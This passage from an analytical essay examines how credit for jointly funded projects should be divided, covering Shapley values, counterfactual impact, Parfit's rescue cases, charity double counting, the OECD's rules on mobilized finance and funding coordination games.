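Besides using the rule to divide credit, Sempere argued in his 2019 post that each funder should choose whatever gives it the highest Shapley value for its money.

The case for Shapley's rule begins with projects like the 12-unit one. Suppose Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. They can jointly fund a project worth 15 units that needs both of them, or each can fund a separate project worth 10. If each expects the other to join, counterfactual impact favors the joint project, but each would have a Shapley value of only 7.5 from it. If they maximize their Shapley values, they fund the separate projects and produce 20 units instead of 15. In Sempere's larger example, each of twenty people would get 5 units from the shared project and 10 from working alone, so they would work alone.

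This advice also works in both versions of the three-funder example. Each funder's share of the 18-unit project is 6 units, which is more than the outside option of 5, but a share of the 12-unit project is only 4. When n equally necessary funders have the same outside option w, V/n is more than w exactly when V is more than nw, so each funder's own comparison gives the same answer as the comparison the group should make.

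When outside options differ, a funder who decides by its Shapley share can make a choice that is worse for the group. Suppose A could produce 8 units elsewhere, while B and C could produce only 1 each. They should fund the 18-unit project together, because separately they would produce only 10 units. But A's share of the project is a third, or 6 units, which is less than the 8 it could produce elsewhere. If A decides by its share, it will decline, and the group will produce 10 units instead of 18.

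Sempere offers an informal proof that the advice works generally. The proof first treats each dollar as a separate agent. Projects with the highest Shapley value per dollar get funded first, and funding continues down the list until the money runs out, which maximizes the total. The money should go to the same projects when the agents are whole funders with budgets, because of the axiom about adding projects together, which Sempere calls "order indifference".

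Funding the projects with the best value per dollar first can go wrong when projects have funding thresholds. Suppose the three funders could also support a $2 million project worth 12.5 units. It would be funded before the $3 million project worth 18 units because it produces 6.25 units per million dollars rather than 6. The remaining $1 million would earn 5 units elsewhere, for a total of 17.5 units instead of 18.

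The other gap is in the step from dollars to funders. The axiom Sempere relies on covers adding up two projects that the same players support, but not merging the players. Merging them changes their shares, as Sempere's vaccination example shows.

### When the larger share is the wrong choice

Sempere's advice fails when A and B have irrevocably paid for the 12-unit project. C's Shapley value for completing it is 4 units, an equal share, so C would wrongly take its outside option.

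Donors who go by their Shapley shares can also give money to a project that doesn't need it. For example, a donor might have $5,000 to give to one of two projects. The first will save three lives, but another donor will fund it anyway, and an extra $5,000 wouldn't help. The second project would save one life and has no other funder. If both donors pay for the first project, each has a share of 1.5 lives, because either could have funded it alone. That is more than the one life the donor could save through the second project, so a donor going by its share would choose the first. Three people would then be saved instead of four.

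Engineers face a similar problem when they program machines to choose their own tasks and have to decide how much reward each machine gets for a joint result. *Distributed control and game design* (2019) gives formulas for the "price of anarchy", which measures how far the worst stable outcome can fall short of the best possible one. It covers both Shapley shares and marginal contributions, which is another name for counterfactual impacts. *Optimal Price of Anarchy in Cost-Sharing Games* (2019) found a rule that, in one setting, had a worst-case guarantee 1.17 times better than the Shapley value's. That would be impossible if Sempere's proof held in general, because Shapley shares would then lose nothing. The rule's guarantee was 1.45 times better than the one for marginal contributions, so Shapley shares still did better than counterfactual impact there. These figures describe worst cases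 when agents share costs, and they are little guide to how much real funders would lose.

Shapley shares have an advantage in such games. *Potential Games are Necessary to Ensure Pure Nash Equilibria in Cost Sharing* (2014) proved that if the shares must add up to the total, only the Shapley value and its weighted variants guarantee a stable outcome. Marginal contributions also guarantee one, but they don't add up to the total. A stable outcome can still be a poor one. If two donors both pay for the three-life project and go by Shapley shares, the outcome is stable because leaving would reduce either donor's credit from 1.5 lives to one.

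Manheim's post led to a long argument about a harder case, in which nobody knows who will succeed. Three teams are trying to develop a vaccine, and each has an independent 50% chance of success. If the other two are certain to try, a team makes the difference only when it succeeds and they both fail, and the chance of that is 12.5%. The three impacts add up to 37.5%, but the chance that at least one team succeeds is 87.5%. Manheim worried that counting impact this way would stop good projects. If a success were worth only three times what a team costs, each team's expected impact would be 0.375 for a cost of 1, and nobody would fund any of them.

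A reader replied that each team's chance of mattering is 12.5% only if the other two are certain to try. If they make the same calculation and drop out, a remaining team's chance of mattering goes up. That seems right, but Shapley values don't help with Manheim's numbers anyway. Each team's share of the 87.5% chance of success is about 29 percentage points, which is worth 0.875 for a cost of 1, so funders using these shares would also turn down all three teams. A single team would have been worth funding, with an expected value of 1.5.

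The same reader gave an example in which shares cause the opposite mistake. A success is worth 8 units and each team costs 2.

| Teams that go ahead | Chance of at least one success | Expected value minus costs |
|---|---|---|
| One | 50% | 2 |
| Two | 75% | 2 |
| Three | 87.5% | 1 |

The best plan is to send one or two teams. The reader first put each team's share above 2 units, and Vasco Grilo, another commenter, corrected this. With N teams, a prize V, and a chance of success p and cost c for each team, the share is [1 − (1 − p)^N]V/N − c, which is a third of a unit for three teams. Because the share is still positive, all three teams would go ahead and together produce 1 unit instead of 2. Grilo answered that a positive share means only that taking part is better than doing nothing, and that teams should compare taking part with their other options.

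Manheim eventually agreed with another critic that Shapley values were "the wrong tool" for such decisions and edited the post. But his narrower point still holds. He had accepted the philosopher Toby Ord's view that the rule suits cases where the other parties' decisions are still "live", and argued that large funders are usually in this position. A big funder may think it is deciding last this year, but its partners will see what it did and adjust next year.

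Ord's condition solves the problem with funder C. If A and B are committed, they are no longer players, which leaves only C. The Shapley value for a single player is just counterfactual impact, so C compares 12 units with 5 and pays. It is then hard to tell which funders are still uncommitted, which again raises the question of what the other funders will do.

### Comparing whole plans

Another repair keeps everyone in the calculation. In the case of the two donors, the problem comes from the value assigned to the first donor acting alone. When the donor considers the three-life project, the calculation assumes it could have saved three lives alone, but when the donor considers the unfunded project, the calculation assumes it could have saved only one. Yet the donor would fund the three-life project if it acted alone, whatever it chooses to do with others.

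So v should be 3 for either donor alone, whichever plan they follow. If both pay for the three-life project, v is also 3 for the two together, and the first donor's share is the average of 3 and 0, or 1.5. If they fund both projects, v is 4 for the two together, and the first donor's share is the average of 3 and 1, or 2. The share is now higher when they fund both projects, as it should be.

This works for any number of funders. The value of the full coalition appears only once in a funder's formula, in the term where that funder joins all the others. In that term, s is n − 1, so the coefficient is (n − 1)!0!/n!, or 1/n. If two plans differ only in that the full coalition achieves d more under one of them, all the other terms are the same, so each funder's share is d/n higher under that plan. Every funder therefore ranks the two plans in order of total value.

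For funder C, this means counting its outside option in every coalition that includes it, and treating A's and B's committed money as worth nothing unless somebody completes the project. If C joins first or second, it adds 5 units. If it joins last, it adds 12 by paying or 5 by going elsewhere. C's share is therefore about 7.3 if it pays (the average of 5, 5 and 12) and 5 if it doesn't.

Sempere applied the same approach to Derek Parfit's rescue cases after Ord suggested that Shapley values might handle some of them badly. Parfit was criticizing what he called the "share-of-the-total view", that people who act together each do an equal share of the good. In the case of the hundred miners, I can either join four others who can work the lift without me or save ten people elsewhere. Joining gives me a share of 20 lives, so on this view I should join them.

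Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, considers how a defender might repair the view. I could subtract from my share whatever my joining takes from the other rescuers' shares. Without me, four people would have had 25 lives each, and with me they have 20 each, so I reduce their shares by a total of 20 and my net share is zero. That gives the right answer, but the repair fails in his Second Rescue Mission, where a hundred people will die unless all four available rescuers join, and I could instead save fifty others on my own. My share of 25 is less than 50, although fifty more people die if I leave. So I must also add the 75 lives by which I raise the other three rescuers' shares, which brings my total to 100. As Parfit observes, nothing then remains of the idea of shares, and the twice-repaired view just recommends the act that leads to the most lives saved.

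Sempere's calculation gets both cases right while still dividing the credit into shares. In the Second Rescue Mission, I bring 50 lives to any group that is too small for the rescue. If I come last of the four, I bring 100 by joining or 50 by leaving. My average is therefore 62.5 if I join and 50 if I leave. With the miners, I bring 10 lives if I am among the first three and 100 if I am the fourth. If I am the fifth, I bring 10 by leaving or none by joining.

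| Case | Better plan: total / own share | Worse plan: total / own share |
|---|---|---|
| Two donors and two projects | 4 / 2 | 3 / 1.5 |
| Funder C and the 12-unit project | 12 / 7.3 | 5 / 5 |
| The miners | 110 / 28 | 100 / 26 |
| The Second Rescue Mission | 100 / 62.5 | 50 / 50 |

In every row, the gap between the shares is the gap between the totals divided by the number of players.

The repaired rule is therefore safe, but funders don't need it to make decisions. To work out the shares, a funder needs the total value under each plan, and once it has those totals it can pick the plan with the highest total. The critic who persuaded Manheim argued similarly that because Shapley values add up to total value, anyone who maximizes their sum is maximizing total value and can skip calculating the shares.

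The repair also doesn't settle which plans a funder can choose between. In the 12-unit version, Shapley's rule correctly favors C paying if A and B are committed, and favors all three spending separately if they can agree on a plan. But the rule doesn't show which of these situations C is in. Much of the appeal of Sempere's original examples came from assuming that all the funders would follow the same advice at once.

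### Outside options, effort and luck

Putting outside options into the coalition values improves decisions, but it strangely gives more credit to contributors with better alternatives. In the Second Rescue Mission, I get 62.5 of the hundred lives and the other three rescuers get 12.5 each, though all four of us did the same thing. My share would have been 25 if I could not have saved anyone elsewhere. Likewise, if A could get 8 units elsewhere and B and C only 1 each, the 18-unit project produces 8 more units than separate spending. Each funder gets credit for its outside option plus a third of that gain, so A gets about 10.7 units and B and C about 3.7 each, though all three gave a million dollars.

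This has some merit, because A gave up more by joining. But nobody can check what A would have done with the money, and each unit by which A exaggerates its outside option moves two thirds of a unit of credit to A from B and C. When dividing credit publicly among funders, it would be better to leave outside options out and accept that the resulting shares are useless for choosing projects.

By 2020 Sempere had become more cautious and listed four reasonable properties that the Shapley value lacks. One is that merging or splitting should make no difference. The others concern effort, luck and what counts as an agent.

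Shapley's rule can give people equal credit for unequal effort. Sempere imagines a project that needs $1,000 and 100 hours of work. Peter Parasite hears about it and phones Anna Altruist, who supplies all the money and all the work. Pamela Philanthropist, in the same position, also phones Anna but supplies half the money and half the work herself. If the call was necessary in both cases, Peter gets as much credit as Pamela. The problem is worse with counterfactual impact, which would credit Peter with the whole project. Treating dollars and hours as the players would give Peter almost no credit, but it would also give almost none to someone whose introduction really did make a project possible.

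Luck is a problem for any measure based on results. Suppose A and B each put $1 million into the 18-unit project when there was only a 10% chance that anyone would supply the third million. They were spending $2 million on an expected 1.8 units when the same money could have produced 10 elsewhere. If C happens to supply the third million, A and B get 6 units of credit each, the same as if they had arranged this beforehand. Sempere suggests basing credit on what a sensible person would have expected at the time, but warns that rewarding anything other than outcomes can end up rewarding incompetence.

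The remaining property is that it shouldn't matter whether a contributor is an agent. Sempere would like a rule that didn't need to distinguish Newton from the apple. *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* (2026) turns this into an objection to shares in general. I might pay $100 to a person who delivers a life-saving medicine, or to a robot that does the same. If people share credit and machines don't, paying the robot counts as twice as good, although the patient survives either way. This is a decisive objection to choosing by shares, but a much weaker one to dividing credit, since we have reasons to thank a courier that don't apply to a robot. One commenter on the essay drew this distinction, saying that its target, the philosopher Leif Wenar, had been talking about assigning credit, not about how to decide.

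Shapley's rule has advantages over counterfactual impact for dividing credit. Newton and Leibniz invented calculus independently, so by the counterfactual measure neither achieved anything, while Shapley's rule gives each half the credit. Sempere also imagines that X kills someone and Y then brings them back to life. If the person's life is worth 100 units and Y was always going to revive them, X's counterfactual impact is zero and Y's is 100. Ozzie Gooen, who wrote several of the puzzles in Sempere's post, pointed out that the pair could do this a hundred times and ask for a reward each time. Their Shapley values are minus 50 and plus 50, which sum to zero, so together they would earn no reward.

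In Parfit's Third Rescue Mission, five people stand on a platform to save a hundred miners when four would have been enough. Together they save the miners, though none of the five individually makes a difference. Parfit at first took this kind of case to show that we must sometimes judge sets of acts and not just single ones. He retracted this in a rough draft, *What We Together Do* (1988), arguing that we never need to appeal to the effects of what we do together. That view is about how people should act and leaves open how to divide the credit among the five.

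Sempere gives each of the five people 20 lives if they all saw the emergency at the same moment. If the fifth saw the other four already going and followed them, Sempere gives the four 25 each and the fifth nothing. That is a sensible way to thank them, but it departs from the claim in the 2019 post that the Shapley value "doesn't care about who comes first". The axioms don't determine whether the four had already settled the outcome before the fifth arrived, so somebody has to make that judgment.

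## Reporting joint results without counting them twice

Two organizations that each claim the whole of a joint result may both be right. Problems arise when people add the claims together, rank organizations by them or use them to set budgets.

Savoie's 2018 post on triple counting was mainly about adding up results across organizations. In its example, a donor hears about effective giving from one group, signs the pledges of two others, and then gives $1,000 through GiveWell. If each of the four organizations spent $500 on reaching this donor, each can report raising two dollars for every dollar it spent, even though together they spent $2,000 to raise $1,000.

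Savoie compared this to the World Health Organization in the 1990s, where separate teams estimated the deaths from each disease. In one poor country, the estimates for malaria, diarrhea, tuberculosis and measles added up to more than 100% of all deaths. Some overlap can occur without any mistake, since a child who had both measles and diarrhea might have lived if either had been prevented. But the estimates influenced government spending on treatment, so they had to add up to no more than the total number of deaths.

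Rankings go wrong when some results overlap and others don't. Suppose one group works alone and raises $15,000 for charity on a budget of $5,000. Two other groups, each with the same budget, jointly raise $20,000 that neither could have raised without the other. The lone group reports $3 per dollar. Each of the other two counts the full $20,000 and reports $4 per dollar, but together they raised only $2 per dollar. A donor who could fund either the lone group or the pair should choose the lone group. But if one of the pair already has its money, the next $5,000 is best spent on its partner.

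The same problem affects budgets. One comment on Savoie's post supposes that GiveWell spends $6 on research and The Life You Can Save, which promotes effective giving, spends $6 on publicizing it. Together they raise $10, and neither would have raised anything alone. If GiveWell will do the research anyway, a donor should pay for the publicity, because $6 brings in $10. A donor large enough to cover both budgets should decline, because $12 brings in only $10. In an intermediate case, paying for the publicity causes GiveWell to raise the other $6 for research. A second commenter pointed out that whether the donor should pay then depends on where that $6 comes from. If it comes from someone who would have wasted it, the donor has still turned $6 into $10. If it would otherwise have gone to equally good charities, the donor has spent $6 to add a net $4.

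### Claiming only part of a result

The first critic of Savoie's post, a researcher at the charity adviser Founders Pledge, made the standard defense that individual impacts needn't add up to the joint impact. Another commenter replied that Savoie's real point was that the organizations should plan together, and the researcher agreed.

80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, replied that the problem was uncommon in practice. It rarely claims more than 30% of the impact of an event or of a change in somebody's career plans. It usually assumes that the person would have made the same change anyway, six months to four years later, and counts only the time gained. The 30% is therefore an estimate of counterfactual impact, not a share of the credit. 80,000 Hours argued that Charity Science, which had helped start the charity Fortify Health, should also claim much less than the charity's full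 impact, because the founders might have started something similar without help or done other useful work.

Estimates like these reduce double counting but can't rule it out. If three organizations each claim 30% of a result, their claims total 90%, but if five do, the total is 150%. The Founders Pledge researcher also noted that counterfactual impact can be larger than it first looks. Early campaigns against pollution from American coal plants, for example, may have drawn other environmental groups away from much less useful work.

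Founders Pledge tried asking policy groups how much credit they deserved for a change in the law, but the researcher couldn't interpret answers like "40%". Asking when the change would have happened without the group worked better. That question is still very hard to answer, but it is at least a factual one.

Savoie proposed that organizations publish their methods, agree on a common one, and let an independent evaluator check the results. Savoie thought independent evaluation was the real solution and the hardest, since understanding one organization well could take months or years of full-time work.

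### How Giving What We Can counts a shared donor

Giving What We Can asks people to pledge at least 10% of their income to effective charities. Whitfield (2025), in *Giving What We Can's 2023–2024 Impact Evaluation*, estimated that the organization had caused $6 of such giving for every dollar it spent. Giving What We Can takes no credit if the pledger would have made the same gift to the same charities without it, but it counts the whole gift if both it and GiveWell were necessary.

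Whitfield acknowledges that some readers will consider this double counting, and defends it as putting usefulness ahead of "correct" attribution. Given that GiveWell exists, the organization should be willing to work as hard for such a donor as the full gift justifies. This is sound advice for Giving What We Can's staff, who can't control whether GiveWell exists. It is less useful to a foundation that funds both organizations, like the donor who covers both $6 budgets.

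The overlap is smaller than the policy suggests because the evaluation first discounts donations heavily. It estimates that an average pledger will give about $100,000 before retiring, but attributes only $15,000 of this to Giving What We Can, after allowing for delay, less effective charities and gifts that would have happened anyway. The evaluation also includes a survey sent to nine of the largest donors who had given through the organization without taking a pledge. Five answered, and only one said the organization had increased their giving, by about $4,000. The evaluation then excludes all non-pledge donors who had given $140,000 or more in a year.

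Organizations that recruit pledgers for Giving What We Can pose a more direct problem, since they and Giving What We Can may both report the same pledge. Giving What We Can's *Impact evaluation toolkit for giving multiplier organisations v0.1* (Whitfield, January 2025) advises groups that raise money for other charities to estimate what proportion of the donations happened because of their work, using donor surveys where they can. Groups without surveys can use figures from earlier evaluations, whose best guesses ranged from 26% to 50%. The toolkit also says that groups should leave out a donation if they already counted that money when the donor took the pledge.

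That stops a group from counting its own results twice, but the toolkit has no rule for dividing a result between groups. It suggests asking donors who else is to thank, without explaining how to use the answers. It also let a partner that had caused a pledge use Giving What We Can's full estimate of the pledge's value, then $21,755. If Giving What We Can also counted the pledge, their combined total would be twice its value.

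Five months later, the evaluation split the $15,000 into $10,000 for winning the pledge and $5,000 for Giving What We Can's work in keeping the pledger involved. Giving What We Can's *2025 Impact evaluation*, which put the return at $7 per dollar, kept the $10,000 figure but raised the amount for winning a trial pledge, a temporary commitment, from $1,000 to $2,000.

### When each funder thinks it is leveraging the other

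Funders can also count each other's money as a result of their own. In 2011 the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative had received free deworming drugs from the charity World Vision, so it told donors that $1 for delivery bought more than $1 worth of treatment. The Against Malaria Foundation's donors paid for nets while other funders paid for shipping and distribution, so each group's contribution looked free to the other.

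Suppose the nets for a campaign cost $6 million and distribution costs $4 million. The net donors can say that each of their dollars paid for $1.67 of the campaign, and the distribution funders can say that each of theirs paid for $2.50. Together, the two groups would be claiming $20 million worth of campaign when the whole campaign cost $10 million. GiveWell's *Leverage in charity* gives the extreme example of a charity that asks 50 million people for $1 each, on condition that all the others give too. Every donor could then claim leverage of 50 million to one.

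Perhaps at most one side of such a deal is changing what the other does. World Vision might have been willing to pay for delivery as well, but given only drugs because it knew this would attract other people's money. In that case, the donors who thought they were leveraging World Vision were saving it money. GiveWell called the two roles "leverager" and "leveragee" and knew of no easy or reliable way to tell them apart.

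It did suggest that donors should be suspicious of a very high ratio. A funder that has put in $9 for every $1 from others probably wants the project enough to pay the last tenth itself, while one that adds only ten cents for every $1 from others is more likely to have joined because of their money. Because of this uncertainty, GiveWell's 2011 method counted every funder's costs, including donated drugs at their market price.

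### Credit for a matched gift

Matching gifts raise the same question on a small scale. Nolan (2023), in *Charitable Matching and Moral Credit*, compares two cases. In the first, Anandi and Boris each give $100 to a charity without influencing each other. In the second, Anandi offers to match the next $100 gift, Boris takes up the offer, and Anandi pays. The charity gets $200 either way, but in the second case both may feel they have done more good than if they had simply given.

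If Anandi and Boris each gave $100 only because the other did, each made a difference of $200. If both would have given regardless, each made a difference of $100. Judging by counterfactual impact, they therefore get more credit if they were unwilling to give alone. Nolan finds it hard to see why they should deserve more than two people who would have given anyway, and thinks it natural to divide the credit for the $200 equally.

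Nolan tests the idea with an imaginary charity called the Charity Multiplier, whose donors all promise to match one another. If 101 people give $100 each, each can claim credit for their own $100 and for $10,000 in matching gifts from the others. Their claims add up to just over $1 million, but the charity has received only $10,100. Nobody should get that much moral credit from an administrative arrangement, so any credit a donor gains for other people's gifts must be subtracted from what those people can claim.

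A matching donor can still deserve some credit for the gift she matched. If Anandi's offer persuaded Boris to give, she contributed more than her own money, as does someone who spends a weekend fundraising. But Boris's share of the credit for his gift should then fall, because the gift was partly her doing. Nolan suspects that people credit the matching donor but forget to reduce the other donor's share, because they notice their influence on others more readily than others' influence on them.

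The confusion extends beyond morality. Nolan points out that a philosopher who thought morality was an illusion, but cared about famine, might still like having a donation matched. So might someone helping to pay for a film to come out sooner. Nolan doesn't rule out a better justification for matching, and allows exceptions for threshold projects, such as a memorial that is no use half-built. A conditional gift makes sense there because it protects the donor from paying for half a memorial, but that doesn't justify claiming credit for the other half.

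### The OECD's rule for public lenders

Governments face this problem with much larger sums. Aid agencies and development banks often lend alongside private investors, and each wants to report how much private money it brought in, or "mobilized". The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that collects statistics on aid, has a detailed rule for dividing that money among the public bodies involved.

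The OECD's *Handbook on measuring and reporting on Mobilised Private Finance* (2025) gives a separate method for each kind of deal. In a syndicated loan, several lenders jointly lend to one borrower, and one of them, the arranger, puts the deal together. Half of the private money counts as mobilized by the arranger, if it is a public institution. The other half is divided among all the public lenders, including the arranger, in proportion to what they lent. If P is the private money, O is all the public money, and a lender put in Oᵢ, then:

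arranger's amount = P/2 + (Oᵢ/O) × P/2

any other public lender's amount = (Oᵢ/O) × P/2

In the handbook's example, a public arranger lends $10 million, a second public institution lends $5 million, and a private investor lends $7 million. The arranger gets credit for $3.5 million of the private loan because of its role, plus two thirds of the remaining $3.5 million, which makes about $5.83 million. The second institution gets credit for the other third, about $1.17 million. The two amounts add up to the $7 million the private investor lent.

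If the arranger is private, its $10 million counts as private money too. The second institution is then the only public lender, and the rule credits it with mobilizing all $17 million. It lends the same $5 million in both cases, but its reported result is nearly 15 times as large. The OECD justifies this on the grounds that no private lender, including the arranger, would have joined without a public one.

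This is an assumption, and the rule does not test it. If the private investor would have lent the $7 million anyway, the public lenders mobilized nothing, but they still report $7 million between them. The method prevents double counting but does not show that any of the money was additional. The arithmetic is easy to check, because each institution must also send the OECD the deal's total public and private sums.

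Giving weight to roles was partly a response to member countries, which objected in 2014 to crediting the arranger alone and wanted the figures to reflect other public financiers' efforts (OECD 2015). Simple proportional shares would have the opposite fault. The OECD's *DAC methodologies for measuring the amounts mobilised from the private sector* (2020) explains in its rules for investment funds that such shares would underestimate small institutions that do much of the work on a deal but invest relatively little.

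For those funds, the OECD divides credit for half of the private money equally among the public investors who take the most risk, and credit for the other half in proportion to all public investment. In its example, two public investors put $10 million and $4 million into the riskiest part of a fund, and a private investor adds $6 million. The smaller public investor gets credit for about $2.36 million. If it had invested the same amount through two separate institutions, they would together have got credit for about $2.86 million, because they would have held two of three equal shares instead of one of two. Lenders in a syndicated loan can't gain this way, because the only fixed share goes to the arranger.

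### The development banks' joint method

The development banks have their own method, which the OECD describes as crediting all of the private money to the institution that led the deal, as shown by the fees it received, whatever other public bodies contributed. The banks' own account, the MDB Task Force on Mobilization's *Mobilization of Private Finance 2024* (2026), is more complicated. It separates direct mobilization, where a fee or mandate letter shows that a bank actively brought in the money, from indirect mobilization, which is the rest of the private money in the project. When several of the banks take part, they divide the private money in proportion to what each committed. They exchange information to avoid overlaps and consider any remaining double counting insignificant.

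Suppose the arranger in the $7 million example is a development bank, and the second lender is a government aid agency that doesn't belong to the banks' group. Under the banks' method, as the OECD describes it, the bank would report the whole $7 million, and the agency would report $1.17 million to the OECD. Anyone who added the two figures would get $8.17 million from a $7 million loan, even though both institutions had followed their rules.

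The banks reported mobilizing $108.7 billion in low- and middle-income countries in 2024. About 49% of this was indirect, and the MDB Task Force on Mobilization acknowledges that indirect mobilization is less strongly connected to the banks' work. The banks reported $87.9 billion for 2023, while the OECD put private money mobilized by official development finance at nearly $70 billion. The two totals cover different institutions and transactions, so the gap doesn't measure double counting.

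The banks and the OECD compared their methods in 2019 but could not agree on a common one. They did agree that the methods differ because the banks designed theirs to show their shareholders what they had achieved, while the OECD designed its own so that figures from many institutions could be added together. The banks planned to publish a revised method in 2026, after the G20 governments asked them to count more kinds of private finance while minimizing double counting.

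### What different shares reward

The choice of rule makes a large difference even in a simple deal. The table shows four ways to divide the same $7 million between the two public lenders.

| Rule | Arranger (lent $10 million) | Other lender (lent $5 million) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | $3.5 million | $3.5 million |
| In proportion to money lent | $4.67 million | $2.33 million |
| OECD's rule | $5.83 million | $1.17 million |
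| Everything to the arranger | $7 million | $0 |

Equal shares, which are also the Shapley values if both lenders were necessary, give small contributors as much credit as large ones and encourage institutions to split up. Proportional shares reward the amount contributed and are hard to manipulate, but they give no credit for finding the borrower or persuading the others to join. Shares based on roles reward that work, but somebody has to decide how much credit it deserves. The OECD's 50% is a convention, and it gives institutions a reason to compete to be the arranger. For funders who only supplied money, proportional shares seem the best default in a published total. A bonus for organizing is reasonable if the funders agree on it before they know how the project turned out.

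None of these rules gives any credit to the people who did the work. The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt has proposed a default that does. It gives a quarter of the credit each to a project's founders and early backers, its current leaders, its current staff and its current funders. Cotton-Barratt expects many projects to depart from this, but suggests assuming that those which don't comment roughly accept it. A project could also announce its own split in advance, for example by offering its donors 40% of the year's impact if they cover its $1 million budget. Publishing the offers would let people check that a project hadn't promised more than 100% in total. Otherwise a founder could tell each of a dozen employees that the project depended on them, and all of them might stay when closing the project would be better.

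It is unclear how organizations like Giving What We Can, which find the donors, fit into the default. One commenter thought a project free to divide its credit as it liked would give such groups only a small fraction, whereas people who argue for funding them often talk as if they deserved most of it.

Cotton-Barratt also wants these splits to guide funding, so the share of credit a project offers its funders matters. In the three-funder example, a quarter of the 18-unit project, split three ways, gives each funder 1.5 units of credit. Each would get only 1.25 units from a quarter of its 5-unit outside option, so the funders would correctly choose the joint project. They would also correctly turn down the 12-unit version, which would give them only 1 unit each. But if the 12-unit project offered its funders 40% while the alternatives still offered a quarter, each funder would get 1.6 units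 from it, and all three would choose the worse project.

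## Funding as a coordination game

However the credit is divided, A's million in the three-funder example buys nothing unless B and C pay too, so each funder's best choice depends on what it expects the other two to do. Game theorists look for a Nash equilibrium in such situations, which is a set of choices, one for each player, in which nobody could do better by changing only their own choice.

The table shows the total value of the $3 million, assuming the three funders decide at the same time and cannot recover money from a failed project.

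| Who else pays | 18-unit version: A pays / doesn't | 12-unit version: A pays / doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Both B and C | 18 / 5 | 12 / 5 |
| One of them | 5 / 10 | 5 / 10 |
| Neither | 10 / 15 | 10 / 15 |

The 18-unit version has two equilibria in which each funder makes a definite choice. In one, all three pay, and any funder that held back would reduce the total from 18 to 5. In the other, nobody pays, and any funder that paid alone would reduce the total from 15 to 10. No other combination is stable. If two pay, for example, the third would want to join them, and each of the two would want to withdraw.

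This game is called a stag hunt, after a story by the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau. A group of hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any of them can leave and catch a hare alone. They all prefer the stag, but a hunter who expects someone else to chase a hare should chase one too. Côté and Steuwer put footbinding in the same class of games.

A funding trap is a stable outcome that no funder can improve alone, although all of them would do better if they left it together. For the 18-unit project, the trap is the outcome in which nobody pays. The 12-unit version has the same two equilibria, but its trap is the outcome in which everybody pays, which yields a total of 12 units instead of the 15 they would get if nobody paid.

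So funders can be trapped in too little joint funding or too much. Too much is probably harder to notice, because a project that never started leaves an obvious gap, whereas the 12-unit project has results and three satisfied funders, each of which can truthfully say that the project needed its money.

### How sure a funder needs to be

Funder A rarely knows what B and C will do, but it can work out how confident it needs to be that both will pay. Let q be the probability that they do. If A pays for the 18-unit project, its million produces 18 units with probability q and nothing otherwise. If A goes elsewhere, its million produces 5 units for certain. B and C spend the same amount either way, so A should pay for the project when 18q is more than 5, which means q is above 5/18, or about 28%.

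The required 28% is the chance that B and C both pay. If they decide independently and are equally likely to pay, each must be at least 53% likely to pay, because 0.53 × 0.53 is about 0.28.

In general, if a project worth V needs n funders, each with an outside option of w, a funder should pay when each of the others will pay with probability greater than (w/V)^(1/(n − 1)). The next table keeps the outside option at 5 units and the project's value at 6 units per funder, as in the 18-unit version.

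| Funders needed | Project's value | Chance that all the others pay | Chance for each of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 42% | 42% |
| 3 | 18 | 28% | 53% |
| 10 | 60 | 8% | 76% |
| 100 | 600 | 0.8% | 95% |

With ten funders, a one-in-twelve chance that the other nine all pay is enough to justify paying, because the last contribution secures the whole project. But for the chance to be that high, each of the nine must be about 76% likely to pay. Each of Hume's thousand neighbors would have to be nearly certain that each of the others would contribute.

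Funders who are confident that the others will pay avoid the first trap but fall into the second. A funder should support the 12-unit project if there is at least a 42% chance that both of the others will pay, or about 65% for each. A funder that thinks each of its partners is 70% likely to pay should therefore support either project, even though the group should start only one of them.

Funders who are fairly but not completely reliable create a worse problem. Suppose each of the three is 75% likely to pay for the 18-unit project. Each is right to pay, given how likely the others are to do so. But all three will pay only about 42% of the time, and in most other cases somebody's money is wasted. The average total is about 11.3 units, compared with 15 if they had all spent separately. Joint funding beats separate spending on average only if each funder is more than 91% likely to pay, or 98%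 with ten funders. A rule for when one funder should pay is therefore a poor guide to whether the group should attempt a project without a firm agreement.

### Shared values and different second choices

A, B and C can solve the problem by talking, since they share values. If A says it will pay, B and C have no reason to doubt it, because A gains nothing by misleading them.

Suppose instead that the funders have different second choices, and each values its own at 5 units but the other two funders' at only 1 unit each. Separate spending is then worth 7 units to each funder, not 15, so all three prefer the 12-unit project and it is no longer a trap. It becomes a trap again only if each funder values the others' second choices at more than 3.5 units apiece. Three foundations that work on unrelated causes could therefore be right to jointly fund a project that three like-minded foundations should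 turn down.

The confidence calculation doesn't change, because A's decision has no effect on what B and C do with their money.

But these funders have a reason to free-ride if a fourth funder, D, also has $1 million and any three of the four can pay for the 18-unit project. If A is the one that stays out, A counts 18 units from the project and 5 from its own second choice, or 23. If somebody else stays out, A counts 18 plus 1, or 19. All four want the project to go ahead, and each would like to be the one that doesn't pay. A funder that announces it has no money left this year may then be telling the truth or angling for the extra 4 units. Four funders with shared values would get 23 whoever stayed out, so they could draw lots. (When either of two funders could pay for everything alone, the only question is which of them will.)

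### When there are more funders than the project needs

In *Participation and the provision of discrete public goods*, Palfrey and Rosenthal (1984) analyzed the general form of this situation. Each member of a group either makes a fixed contribution or doesn't, and a project that benefits all of them goes ahead if enough do. They found that it is always an equilibrium for exactly as many members to contribute as the project needs. With four funders and a project that needs three, there are four such equilibria, one for each funder that might stay out.

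These equilibria require the funders to know who is supposed to pay. Nöldeke and Peña (2020), in *Group size and collective action in a binary contribution game*, studied what happens when they don't, so that everybody contributes with the same probability p. If n people could contribute and the project needs k of them, one person's contribution is pivotal when exactly k − 1 of the others contribute. The chance of that is:

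[(n − 1)! / ((k − 1)!(n − k)!)] × p^(k − 1) × (1 − p)^(n − k)

Contributing is worthwhile for A if the chance that its contribution decides the outcome is greater than the cost of contributing divided by the benefit of success. For the 18-unit project with four possible funders, that chance is 3p²(1 − p), where p is the chance that each other funder contributes. It is above the required 5/18 when p is between about 39% and 88%. A should stay out below that range because the others will probably raise too little, and above it because they will probably raise enough without A.

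The game therefore has three equilibria: nobody pays, each funder pays with a probability of 39%, or each pays with a probability of 88%. The middle one is a tipping point. If funders expect each other to pay with a probability slightly above 39%, paying becomes attractive and the probability climbs toward 88%. If they expect slightly less, it falls to zero.

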